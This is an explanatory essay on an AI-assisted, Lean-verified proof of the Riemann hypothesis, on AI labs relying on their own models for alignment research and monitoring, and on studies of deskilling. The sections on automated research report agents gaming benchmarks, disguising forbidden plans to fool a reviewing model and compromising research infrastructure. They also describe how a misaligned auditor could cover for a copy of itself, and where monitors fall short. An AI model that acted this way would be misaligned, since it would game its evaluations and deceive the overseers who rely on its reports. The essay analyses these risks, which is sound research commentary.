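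The communities also had to make sure that Alpöge and Claude had proved the right statement. Specialists had written a formal definition of the Riemann hypothesis for Mathlib well over a year before there was a proof, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) describe it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, except for the zeros at the negative even numbers. The definition also excludes *s* = 1, where the function has no value but Lean assigns it one by convention. Two independent comparison tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's files matches this definition.

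Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked which axioms the proof depends on and found that its five main theorems use only Lean's three standard ones. Two of these concern when statements or objects count as equal, and the third lets a proof pick an element from any non-empty collection without a rule for choosing it. If Claude had skipped a step or assumed the hypothesis somewhere in the 17 million lines, the check would have shown an extra axiom.

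Finally, several kernels checked the logic itself. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that nanoda accepted the proof in 27 minutes and 42 seconds and con-leche in just over three minutes. A third checker, lean4lean, accepted every file, though Sutherland had to raise a limit on computing steps that five of them had hit. These kernels were written separately, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains. Con-leche and another checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. The official kernel had approved the files one by one, but on 22 November it was still rechecking the complete export, according to *Гипотеза Римана* (2026).

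Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all these programs had unnoticed bugs at once. That leaves out some remote possibilities. Lean's axioms might contradict one another, and then the kernels would accept a proof of anything. The guarantees for con-leche and con-ron cannot rule this out without further assumptions, because Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Mathlib's definition might also contain a mistake that number theorists have overlooked. Sutherland looked for one by checking whether the theorem yields other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis. By 1 December people had raised technical quibbles but documented no serious error. These doubts are much smaller than those usually raised by a long proof that only human referees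 have read.

### What the checkers certified about the generalized hypothesis

Alpöge also claimed a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a name used for several statements of different strength. The checkers certified it for all Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families of L-functions that the hypothesis has been extended to. Mathematicians use Dirichlet L-functions to study primes in evenly spaced sequences of whole numbers, much as they use the zeta function to study all primes. For example, these functions describe how evenly the primes are divided among those ending in 1, 3, 7 and 9.

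James McKee of Royal Holloway told New Scientist that many results that depended on the generalized hypothesis now become theorems, as RMF24's *Czy AI pomogła rozwiązać jedną z największych zagadek matematyki?* reports. One is that a fast test for prime numbers, published by Gary Miller in 1976, always gives the correct answer, which requires the hypothesis only for Dirichlet L-functions. Other results still depend on unproven cases. Christopher Hooley showed in 1967 that there are infinitely many primes *p* for which the decimal digits of 1/p take as long as possible to repeat, as those of 1/7 do, but he assumed the hypothesis for functions outside the Dirichlet family.

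On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced an extension to some of these other functions. According to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, the company's formal proof takes three published theorems as additional axioms. A check the next day confirmed that it assumes only those three, but someone still has to verify that the formal versions match the published theorems. Alpöge's proof didn't need this ordinary but slow work because it rests on Mathlib alone.

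### From 17 million lines to a text people can read

Alpöge said he had published only code because a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long, and newspapers around the world repeated the figure. WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している* reports that he said on 23 November that the figure had been a joke and that he found enormous numbers funny. Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann* said that nobody could yet estimate the true length. Abhishek Saha, a number theorist in London, expected mathematicians to shorten it to under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000.

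The best figures for the proof's length now come from two reconstructions in ordinary mathematical language. The rh-lean-roadmap project produced one of 1,687 pages, and the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki prepared another of 1,155. Both relied heavily on AI, and at the start of December no one had independently reviewed either in full.

The code shrank even faster. On 25 November Luke Sernau of Anthropic, working with colleagues and Claude, released a version of 76,000 lines, 99.6% shorter than the original. It proves the same five theorems and passed independent checks. They also released a more readable version of about 300,000 lines, because the shortest code tends to be cryptic.

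Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo set out the argument in 15 steps. According to Root.cz, the central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but cannot be very large. For instance, a whole number divisible by 1,024 must be at least 1,024 unless it is zero. Stepanov exploited the same kind of tension, but used repeated zeros instead of divisibility and degree instead of size. The objects come from elliptic curves and theta functions, which mathematicians had not expected to find behind the distribution of primes.

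MeteoWeb reports that on 2 December Olga Holtz of Berkeley published *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, a six-page note that draws on Sernau's and Rubinstein's work. A text that short can only give the main argument and rely on other results for the rest, but specialists often first learn a proof this way.

Mathematicians hardly depend on Claude any more to know that the theorem is true. The files are public, and anyone with a large computer can check them. Sernau's version is just as reliable, although it came from the same company and the same AI model, because the kernel would have rejected any error.

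No program checks the explanations in this way, so if an AI system misdescribes a step in a 1,155-page text, a reader may learn a wrong reason for a true theorem. For now, some of the dependence has moved from the proof to its explanation. *Stratonovich Waves Driven by Space-Time Gaussian Noise* (2026), which discusses a different AI-assisted proof, recommends that people understand a long argument first and simplify it afterwards, using AI to test each shortcut. In the Riemann case, much of the shortening came first. That may have been the only practical order, since no one could have begun by reading 17 million lines, but it means that Claude helped decide what mathematicians would see.

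There is some reason to expect this dependence to shrink. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says he has condensed a 49-page OpenAI paper on the weaker October result to half a page. But he was unusually well prepared, because OpenAI's results on the zeta function used techniques from his earlier work with Alexander Dunn (kwnorton, 2026, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*). Readers of the Riemann proof must know several distant fields equally well. Proving a new theorem with its method, and without an AI system, would be a convincing sign that they have absorbed it. Axiom Math's extension does not meet that test.

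### The dispute over whether this is a proof

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) doubt that Alpöge's files should be called a proof. They write that for most of history, nobody could prove a theorem without grasping the ideas that make it true. Those ideas grew out of earlier mathematics, and other people could discuss and extend them. Readers could also, in principle, check a proof alone, so they had a reason to believe the theorem without relying on anyone's word. De Toffoli and Duede therefore want to reserve the word "proof" for arguments that people can share and understand, and that give them insight.

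The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* collects similar complaints from several mathematicians. Radziwiłł said that mathematics is about asking "why?" and that the proof does not answer this at all. Andrew Granville of Montreal called the release "garbled" and thought Alpöge should have written an intelligible account first. Brian Conrad of Stanford found it "frankly completely outrageous" to publish a proof without fully understanding it. *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) is milder. It accepts Lean-verified proofs as mathematicians accept long, boring calculations, but holds that a machine's proof becomes mathematics only after people have extracted it, criticised it and connected it with what they already understand.

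Others were content to know the result before they understood the proof. James Maynard said that the proof, once people properly understand it, could be among "the absolute pinnacles of mathematical results". Tao expected it to take time to digest but pointed out that readers could at least consult a human author, unlike readers of OpenAI's October papers. Alpöge might still need Claude's help to answer questions about higher-rank automorphic forms.

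Part of this dispute is about a word. People can disagree about De Toffoli and Duede's definition and still agree that the theorem is true and that they do not understand the argument. De Toffoli and Duede's point about checking a proof alone is more substantial. It was strong on 20 November but weaker five days later, because an expert spending a minute on each line could work through Sernau's short version in about 160 working days. That would be miserable, but not obviously worse than reading some of the longest human proofs.

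The word "empty" is now the hardest to defend. In March, Tao had told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require new mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Rubinstein's account is right, the proof contains such a connection, which he found in less than two weeks. Conrad's complaint still holds, because Alpöge left most of the explanation of his result to others. But if Alpöge had waited until he understood it, others would have kept working on a solved problem.

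### Two earlier arguments about proof and understanding

Mathematicians had a similar quarrel fifty years ago. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. If some map needed five colours, there would be a smallest such map. Appel and Haken showed that this map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to check, for each arrangement, that if the smaller map left after removing it can be coloured with four colours, so can the whole map. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore can't contain any of the arrangements, so no such map exists.

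The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem, and that accepting it meant accepting a kind of experiment as mathematics. Most mathematicians came to accept the theorem anyway, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version of the proof that a proof assistant could check. De Toffoli and Duede continue Tymoczko's line of argument.

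The four-colour theorem is a reassuring precedent for whether such a proof is true, but a misleading one for how well people can understand it. Appel and Haken knew exactly why their argument worked, because they had designed the strategy and told the computer which cases to check. The part that nobody could survey was routine. Claude supplied some of the main ideas in the Riemann proof, so at first people didn't understand the strategy itself, but they could hope to learn much more by studying it. Other mathematicians worked on the four-colour theorem for two decades and reduced the list to 633 arrangements, which they still needed a computer to check, because the theorem seems to be true for a great many separate reasons. The main idea of the Riemann proof turned out to fit into 15 steps.

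A more recent case was closer in method. In 2020 Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, asked for a formal check of a theorem he thought might be his most important, because he still had doubts about his proof. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes on his website that volunteers verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it. But Scholze had written the proof himself and could answer their questions.

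In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the Fields medallist William Thurston discussed the controversy over the proof of the four-colour theorem. He thought it had little to do with doubts about whether the theorem was true, and that people also wanted to understand it. For Thurston, the mathematician's job was to advance human understanding of mathematics, and proving theorems was one way to do it.

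Thurston had learned this partly from a mistake. In the 1970s he proved many theorems about foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, but wrote them up in a style few people could absorb. Within a few years other mathematicians had largely abandoned the subject. Advisers told students to stay away because Thurston was "cleaning out" the field, although he believed plenty of good problems remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into teaching people the background, and many of them went on to prove results of their own.

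Thurston's experience supports the Fields medallists who feared that AI would sterilise mathematics, since one fast prover was enough to drive others out of a field. It also suggests that the prover can prevent this by explaining more and proving less. Alpöge intends to understand the argument and "to write it properly". But an AI company has much less reason to slow down than Thurston had, because each new theorem brings it publicity and a good explanation of an old one brings very little. AI may also have an advantage, because a company could run one copy of a model to prove theorems and another to teach them, whereas Thurston had to choose how to spend his own time. Anthropic has so far done some of both.

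### A human rival and the million-dollar prize

Without Claude, people might still have proved the hypothesis before long. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, released an unfinished proof of about 940 pages. He had worked on it for almost 12 years and taken a completely different route. He did not use AI, partly because he feared that a model would use his ideas without giving him credit. Conrad, who had supervised his doctorate, called the proof credible and saw no major gaps. Masullo said it was not ready to submit and contained many imperfections.

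For now, mathematicians have better grounds for believing Alpöge and Claude's proof, which nobody has read in full, than Masullo's, which he wrote by hand. If Masullo's argument holds up, they will have a second proof whose author can explain every page, and reason to think that mathematics did not depend on Claude for its most famous theorem. They would still depend on companies to prove such theorems as quickly as they are now being proved. Because of that speed, Masullo has already had to publish a draft he was not ready to show.

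The hypothesis is another of the Clay Institute's Millennium Prize Problems, but the institute has not yet followed the Lean community in accepting the proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, called the announcement one of "historic significance", but on 22 November the institute's website still listed the hypothesis as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). According to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it before the institute will consider an award. No award is therefore possible before the end of 2028. A journal would presumably want a paper that its referees can read, so to qualify for the prize, Alpöge will first have to finish understanding his proof.

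## AI laboratories whose researchers rely on the models they study

Alpöge could not follow all of Claude's proof, but he did not have to trust Claude, because independent programs checked every step. Some of his colleagues at Anthropic work on alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend. They study, for example, whether Claude deceives people or cheats on its tasks, and no proof assistant can answer such questions. These researchers increasingly have Claude write their code, run their experiments and grade the results, so a fault in Claude could also distort the evidence about that fault.

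### How much of the research AI does

Nearly all the figures come from the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, criticises the evidence for depending almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases".

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of AI's share in the company's research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the underlying scale, developed by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic reported that Claude led less than 1% of its AI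 research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

"Leads" suggests more than the definition does, since a person still supplies the prompt and supervises the work. Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its own models did the rating. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Small rating errors can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, as long as the models applied the same standard to both months, but the exact level is less certain.

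OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. That figure measures running time, so it includes time agents spend on useless ideas.

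OpenAI also reports that its agents succeed more often than they did in January. An AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company excluded cases where the outcome was uncertain. Open-ended tasks probably have uncertain outcomes more often than routine ones, so the reported success rates may be too high. Over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

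### What Anthropic's engineers fear losing

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them, publishing the results that December. The staff said they used Claude in about 60% of their work, but more than half thought they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it. They preferred to hand over tasks that were dull, unimportant or easy to check, and kept design decisions and high-level planning for themselves.

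Many Anthropic employees were pleased that Claude let them work outside their specialities, but some worried about losing deeper skills. An engineer who tracks down a fault by hand reads a lot of irrelevant code and learns how the system works. If Claude finds the fault, she misses that chance to learn. Anthropic called this a "paradox of supervision", because people need coding skills to supervise Claude, and relying on Claude may erode those skills. One engineer used Claude mainly where he already knew what a good answer looked like, which he had learned by programming without it. New engineers may never get that training. A few people sometimes solved problems without Claude to maintain their skills.

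Colleagues also consult one another less. Some senior staff at Anthropic missed having junior colleagues come to them with questions. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours to help with experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but answering questions also helps senior researchers learn what newcomers misunderstand.

These are people's impressions of their own work, given to their employer. The non-profit METR (2026), which tests advanced AI systems, criticised Anthropic for relying on a different staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought that survey gave little evidence about risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing, and because people answer such questions inaccurately. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* kept the criticism after accounting for Anthropic's planned changes.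 In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. People who misjudge their speed may also misjudge their skills, in either direction, so only direct tests can show whether the engineers are right to worry.

Supervision has become harder to avoid since the survey. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. According to The Decoder, human code review is now the bottleneck.

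### Automated researchers that fix other models

Could AI agents do a whole piece of alignment research, rather than help with one? Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the job of retraining small, freely available models to remove one bad behaviour at a time. They chose ten:

- sycophancy, or giving way to a user's mistaken belief;
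- complying with harmful requests in disguise (jailbreaks);
- obeying instructions hidden in a document;
- seeking power;
- deception;
- making claims that a source does not support;
- social bias;
- violating privacy;
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants;
- concealing uncertainty.

For each failure, the researchers picked three to five benchmarks, which are scored sets of test cases. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour, received a score and started again, with access to everything the other agents had tried.

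The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 60% to 80% on a benchmark has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the shares closed on each benchmark, which for three benchmarks is the cube root of their product. If a method closes 40%, 40% and 5% of the gaps, the average is 28% but the geometric mean is 20%. A method that makes no improvement on one benchmark scores zero. An agent therefore gained little by fixing the behaviour on one test and neglecting it on another. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

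The agents improved the scores for all ten failures. Their best methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark no agent had seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents could correct their mistakes. The study also reports only the best of the agents' roughly 150 attempts per failure.

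Choosing the best of so many attempts inflates the score. Suppose 150 methods would each truly close 30% of the gap, and chance shifts each measurement by about three percentage points (one standard deviation). The highest of the 150 scores would then be around 38%. The people were also easy to beat on three of the seven failures, because none of their ideas for those failures both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. Some of those ideas might have worked after a few rounds of testing.

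These grounds do not justify dismissing the result. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150, so a laboratory can afford to let agents try hundreds of methods. The 30 runs that started from human ideas did about as well as the 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. But people had already decided what would count as success by choosing the failures and the tests.

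### Sound engineering in papers not worth publishing

The same model did much worse on research questions that came without a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference but not made public. One asked how far people can control the "personas" that language models adopt. The other asked how a model that makes predictions from tables of data could detect that new data differ too much from what it knows. Claude got six days for each question, $3,000 of computing for its own reasoning, and rented processors for experiments. The human researchers then graded its papers as they would a conference submission.

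The agents did all the engineering, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups, ran hundreds of experiments and produced full papers. But the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent working on personas had planned at least 36 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when its first method showed some promise. The agent working on tables tried several warning signs, found that none worked, and argued that no such sign could work. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

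The agents' own AI reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. However, it listed the fatal objections among many minor ones, and the agents treated them all alike. They needed to redesign the experiments, but they only added caveats and narrowed their claims. No one can tell how good the reviewing program was, because a program that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

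Such a paper could easily impress a busy reader. We tend to take thorough checks and code that reproduces every result as signs of a careful scientist, because a person who goes to that much trouble has usually also thought about whether the experiment is worth doing. An AI agent can do all this work without asking that question. One of the main complaints about the persona study was that the agent had picked the traits to test by hand, without a good reason, a problem that someone who checked only the code and the numbers would have missed.

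Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew an AI had written them and had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that several members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw most of the same failures, though this agent did find real data to work with. Companies have since released stronger models, which may do better.

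The two studies are consistent. Agents can search very effectively for a solution once people have defined success, but in mid-2026 they were poor at judging what would settle an open question. Much of alignment research requires that judgement, and a laboratory doing it has no original authors who already know the answer.

### When a model supplies the evidence about itself

Anthropic's safety research appears to rely on AI more than its other AI research does. The company estimates that in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research but 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. If those estimates are right, the AI-driven share of computing was about twice as high for safety work as for AI research overall.

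In the study by Chen and colleagues, a single model, Claude Opus 4.8, proposed the methods, approved the code and made the final decision about which agents had cheated. It confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewing model would approve it. The researchers excluded all 39 cases, but the 2.4% includes only the cheating that AI monitors detected.

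In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 chose training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, the best resulting version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. The audit used Petri, a tool in which AI models act out difficult situations with the model under test and judge its behaviour. Sonnet 5 had spent the 60 hours trying to raise the score on this same audit, so the 65% is weaker evidence of alignment than the same score on an independent test would be.

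A laboratory may learn nothing from an audit if the auditor is a copy of the model being audited. Suppose the laboratory thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerously misaligned. An independent audit passes 95% of sound models and 30% of misaligned ones, so if the model passes, the chance that it is misaligned falls to about 7% (0.06 out of 0.82). Now suppose the auditor is a copy of the model, and a misaligned copy would cover up the problem. The model then has a 95% chance of passing whether or not it is misaligned, so a pass leaves the chance of misalignment at 20%, although the written report may look just as reassuring.

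Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that research by honest AI agents could still mislead a laboratory. Many alignment tasks have no clear standard of success, and people are poor at supervising them. Systematic errors could therefore escape both the researchers and their agents, leaving the laboratory confident that an unsafe model was safe. Closely related models are especially likely to miss the same errors.

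The researchers' reliance on the models they study is not completely circular. The model confirmed 39 cases of cheating by its copies, so it does not always protect them. Some of the benchmarks use fixed rules that an AI judge cannot change, and the operating system blocked access to the hidden test data, so keeping it hidden did not depend on the agents' good behaviour. Researchers can also test an AI judge on cases where they already know the answer, though good results there are much less reassuring about kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet recognised.

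The main claims therefore need different outside checks:

| Claim | What produced the rating | A more independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude leads 26% of Anthropic's AI research | Anthropic's own models | Outsiders rate a sample of the same records |
| OpenAI's agents succeed more often | An AI classifier | The researchers who set the tasks grade a random sample |
| 2.4% of automated researchers' methods involved cheating | AI monitors, with Opus 4.8 confirming | People read cases that the monitors did not flag |
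| Opus 4.8 trained by Sonnet 5 comes close to the released version | The audit that Sonnet 5 trained it to pass | Another organisation runs a different audit |
| Agents' papers fell short of conference standard | Human authors of the original papers | Other experts grade the papers without knowing who wrote them |

Daily monitoring relies on automation even more. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and flagged one or two in every thousand, or about 100,000 a week. It passed roughly 50 of these to people, which is about one in every one to two million records reviewed. No company could have people read every record, but because people see so few, it is important to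 know what the automated filters miss.

### What embedded evaluators could add

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for outside evaluators to work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They could watch models during training, follow decisions about those models and talk to staff. At present, outsiders often cannot test the same system that insiders use. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited what its Fable 5 model could do in frontier AI research.

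An embedded evaluator could best address circularity by reading a random sample of the records that no monitor flagged. If she reads 300 of the automated researchers' unflagged attempts and finds no cheating, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% contain cheating of a kind she would recognise. She could also have another company's model grade the same work, or write tests that the laboratory's agents never see. Random sampling would help little against a rare disaster, because her sample would almost certainly miss a fault found in one record out of a million. She also needs to understand the research well enough to notice a bad experiment in a well-presented report.

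An embedded evaluator's independence matters as much as her access. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, directly for its evaluation work, though Anthropic wants public or pooled funding in the long run. The two were already business partners. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude as part of a joint effort to bring it to other businesses. Accenture may do the work well, but the payment and the partnership both give it a commercial reason to avoid an embarrassing finding. Anthropic was also discussing pilots in which non-profits, including METR, would cover their own costs.

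METR's experience suggests that money is not the only obstacle. Anthropic gave METR a high level of access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but kept the right to remove non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and whether its findings depended on that material. Readers therefore know where the gaps are, but must rely on METR's judgement of evidence that even METR and Anthropic's own researchers found hard to interpret.

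### Losing access to a model

Unlike mathematicians, who depend on other companies for their best models, researchers in these laboratories use their own employer's models, but the employer can restrict their use. In July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it imposed stricter security on GPT-6 Astra. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for certain training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. They made up about 85% of the drop by using other models.

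The researchers changed which models they studied, but they still had agents to help them. Experiments per active researcher reached a record that month. The episode suggests that a laboratory can replace one model with another quite easily, but it does not show how well its researchers would work without any. The engineers at Anthropic who sometimes work without Claude come closer to testing this, though they can choose problems they expect to solve.

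## Studies of what reliance does to skill and to the choice of questions

Anthropic's engineers could only guess whether they were losing skills by relying on Claude. A few studies have measured such effects directly by testing how people perform without the AI. No one has yet run such a study on scientists who have spent years working with a more capable AI partner, so the best evidence comes from doctors, programmers and school students.

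Deskilling can mean losing an ability or never acquiring it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues for measuring the two separately, because an expert who stops practising is in a different position from a beginner who never started.

### Experienced doctors working without AI

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the patient's bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors are judged by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

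Four Polish clinics introduced an AI system for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648). Allowing for chance, the data are consistent with a fall of between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Marcin Romańczyk told Fortune (2025) that the result surprised him and that he suspected overreliance on the AI.

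A before-and-after comparison cannot establish this, because anything else that changed that winter could also have caused the fall. For example, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones, and the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex, but they had no record of how long the doctors spent looking and did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. Figures from similar clinics without AI over the same months would have helped a great deal.

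The fall was also very uneven. The rate for the five women doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The women did about a quarter of the examinations but account for roughly two-thirds of the overall fall. AI may affect some people much more than others, but a result that depends on so few doctors could easily have a local cause.

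Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues dismiss another explanation by arguing that such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much in skill over a few months, but that argument also counts against deskilling. A lapse of attention is more plausible, and they cite two experiments that give it some support. In one, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them, and in the other, doctors detected fewer breast cancers when they expected its help. Doctors can presumably regain attention much faster than lost skill.

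The closest thing to a replication, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline. It followed doctors at a single centre for three years after the centre installed AI in half of its examination rooms, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without, matched for similar patients. In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with a high detection rate maintained it, and those who started with a low rate showed no significant change. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this "a reassuring signal".

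This study is also observational, but it lasted much longer, and a real loss of skill should be easier to see after three years than after three months. The Polish result therefore looks more like a local or temporary effect than a general one. However, doctors in both studies still did about half of their examinations without AI, which may have protected the doctors in the longer study. Neither study measured the effect on doctors who always have the AI switched on, and a scientist who consults her AI partner every working day is more like those doctors.

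### Beginners who learn with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning, because it includes randomised trials. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked programmers to complete tasks with an unfamiliar library (a collection of ready-made code) and let a randomly chosen group use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library that mainly tested how well they could read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it.

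The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without AI, according to Anthropic. The gap was largest on questions about finding faults. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could have been due to chance.

How people used the assistant seems to have affected how much they learned. Shen and Tamkin distinguished six patterns of use, three of which preserved learning. In those three, people asked only about concepts, asked for explanations along with the code, or had the assistant write the code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. People who handed over the whole task saved some time but learned little about the library.

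This is sensible advice, but weakly supported. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) notes that the trial had only 52 participants and that the patterns came from small groups which nobody compared with a formal test. Participants were randomly assigned to work with or without the assistant, but those who had it chose how to use it, and the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been more curious or more able. The main result is firmer, though with so few people the true effect could be much smaller or larger than the measured one. *Opinionated Read* points out that both researchers have ties to Anthropic. In this case that makes the finding more credible, because it is awkward for a company that sells programming assistants.

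*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger trial, held in a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students were divided into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions, which covered about 15% of the semester's curriculum. While practising, one group used GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. All three groups then took a test without AI.

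KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the group without AI:

| | Practice problems solved | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | about the same |

Bastani and colleagues conclude that students with GPT Base used it as a "crutch". The tutor largely removed the harm, but its students did no better on the test than those who had practised alone, even though they had solved more than twice as many practice problems. Good work done with an AI is therefore poor evidence of what someone can do without it. It would be a mistake, for example, for a supervisor to judge a doctoral student's own ability by the papers she had written with a superhuman partner.

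It would be hard to build a similar tutor for researchers. Turkish teachers could help design the hints because they knew how to solve the problems, and nobody was waiting for the answers. A scientist works on questions that no human has answered, and if her AI partner knows an answer, she has good reason to want it immediately. Withholding a result about a drug for the sake of her education would be hard to defend. A doctoral student could still use such a tutor to learn established material, and a researcher could attempt a problem herself before asking the AI.

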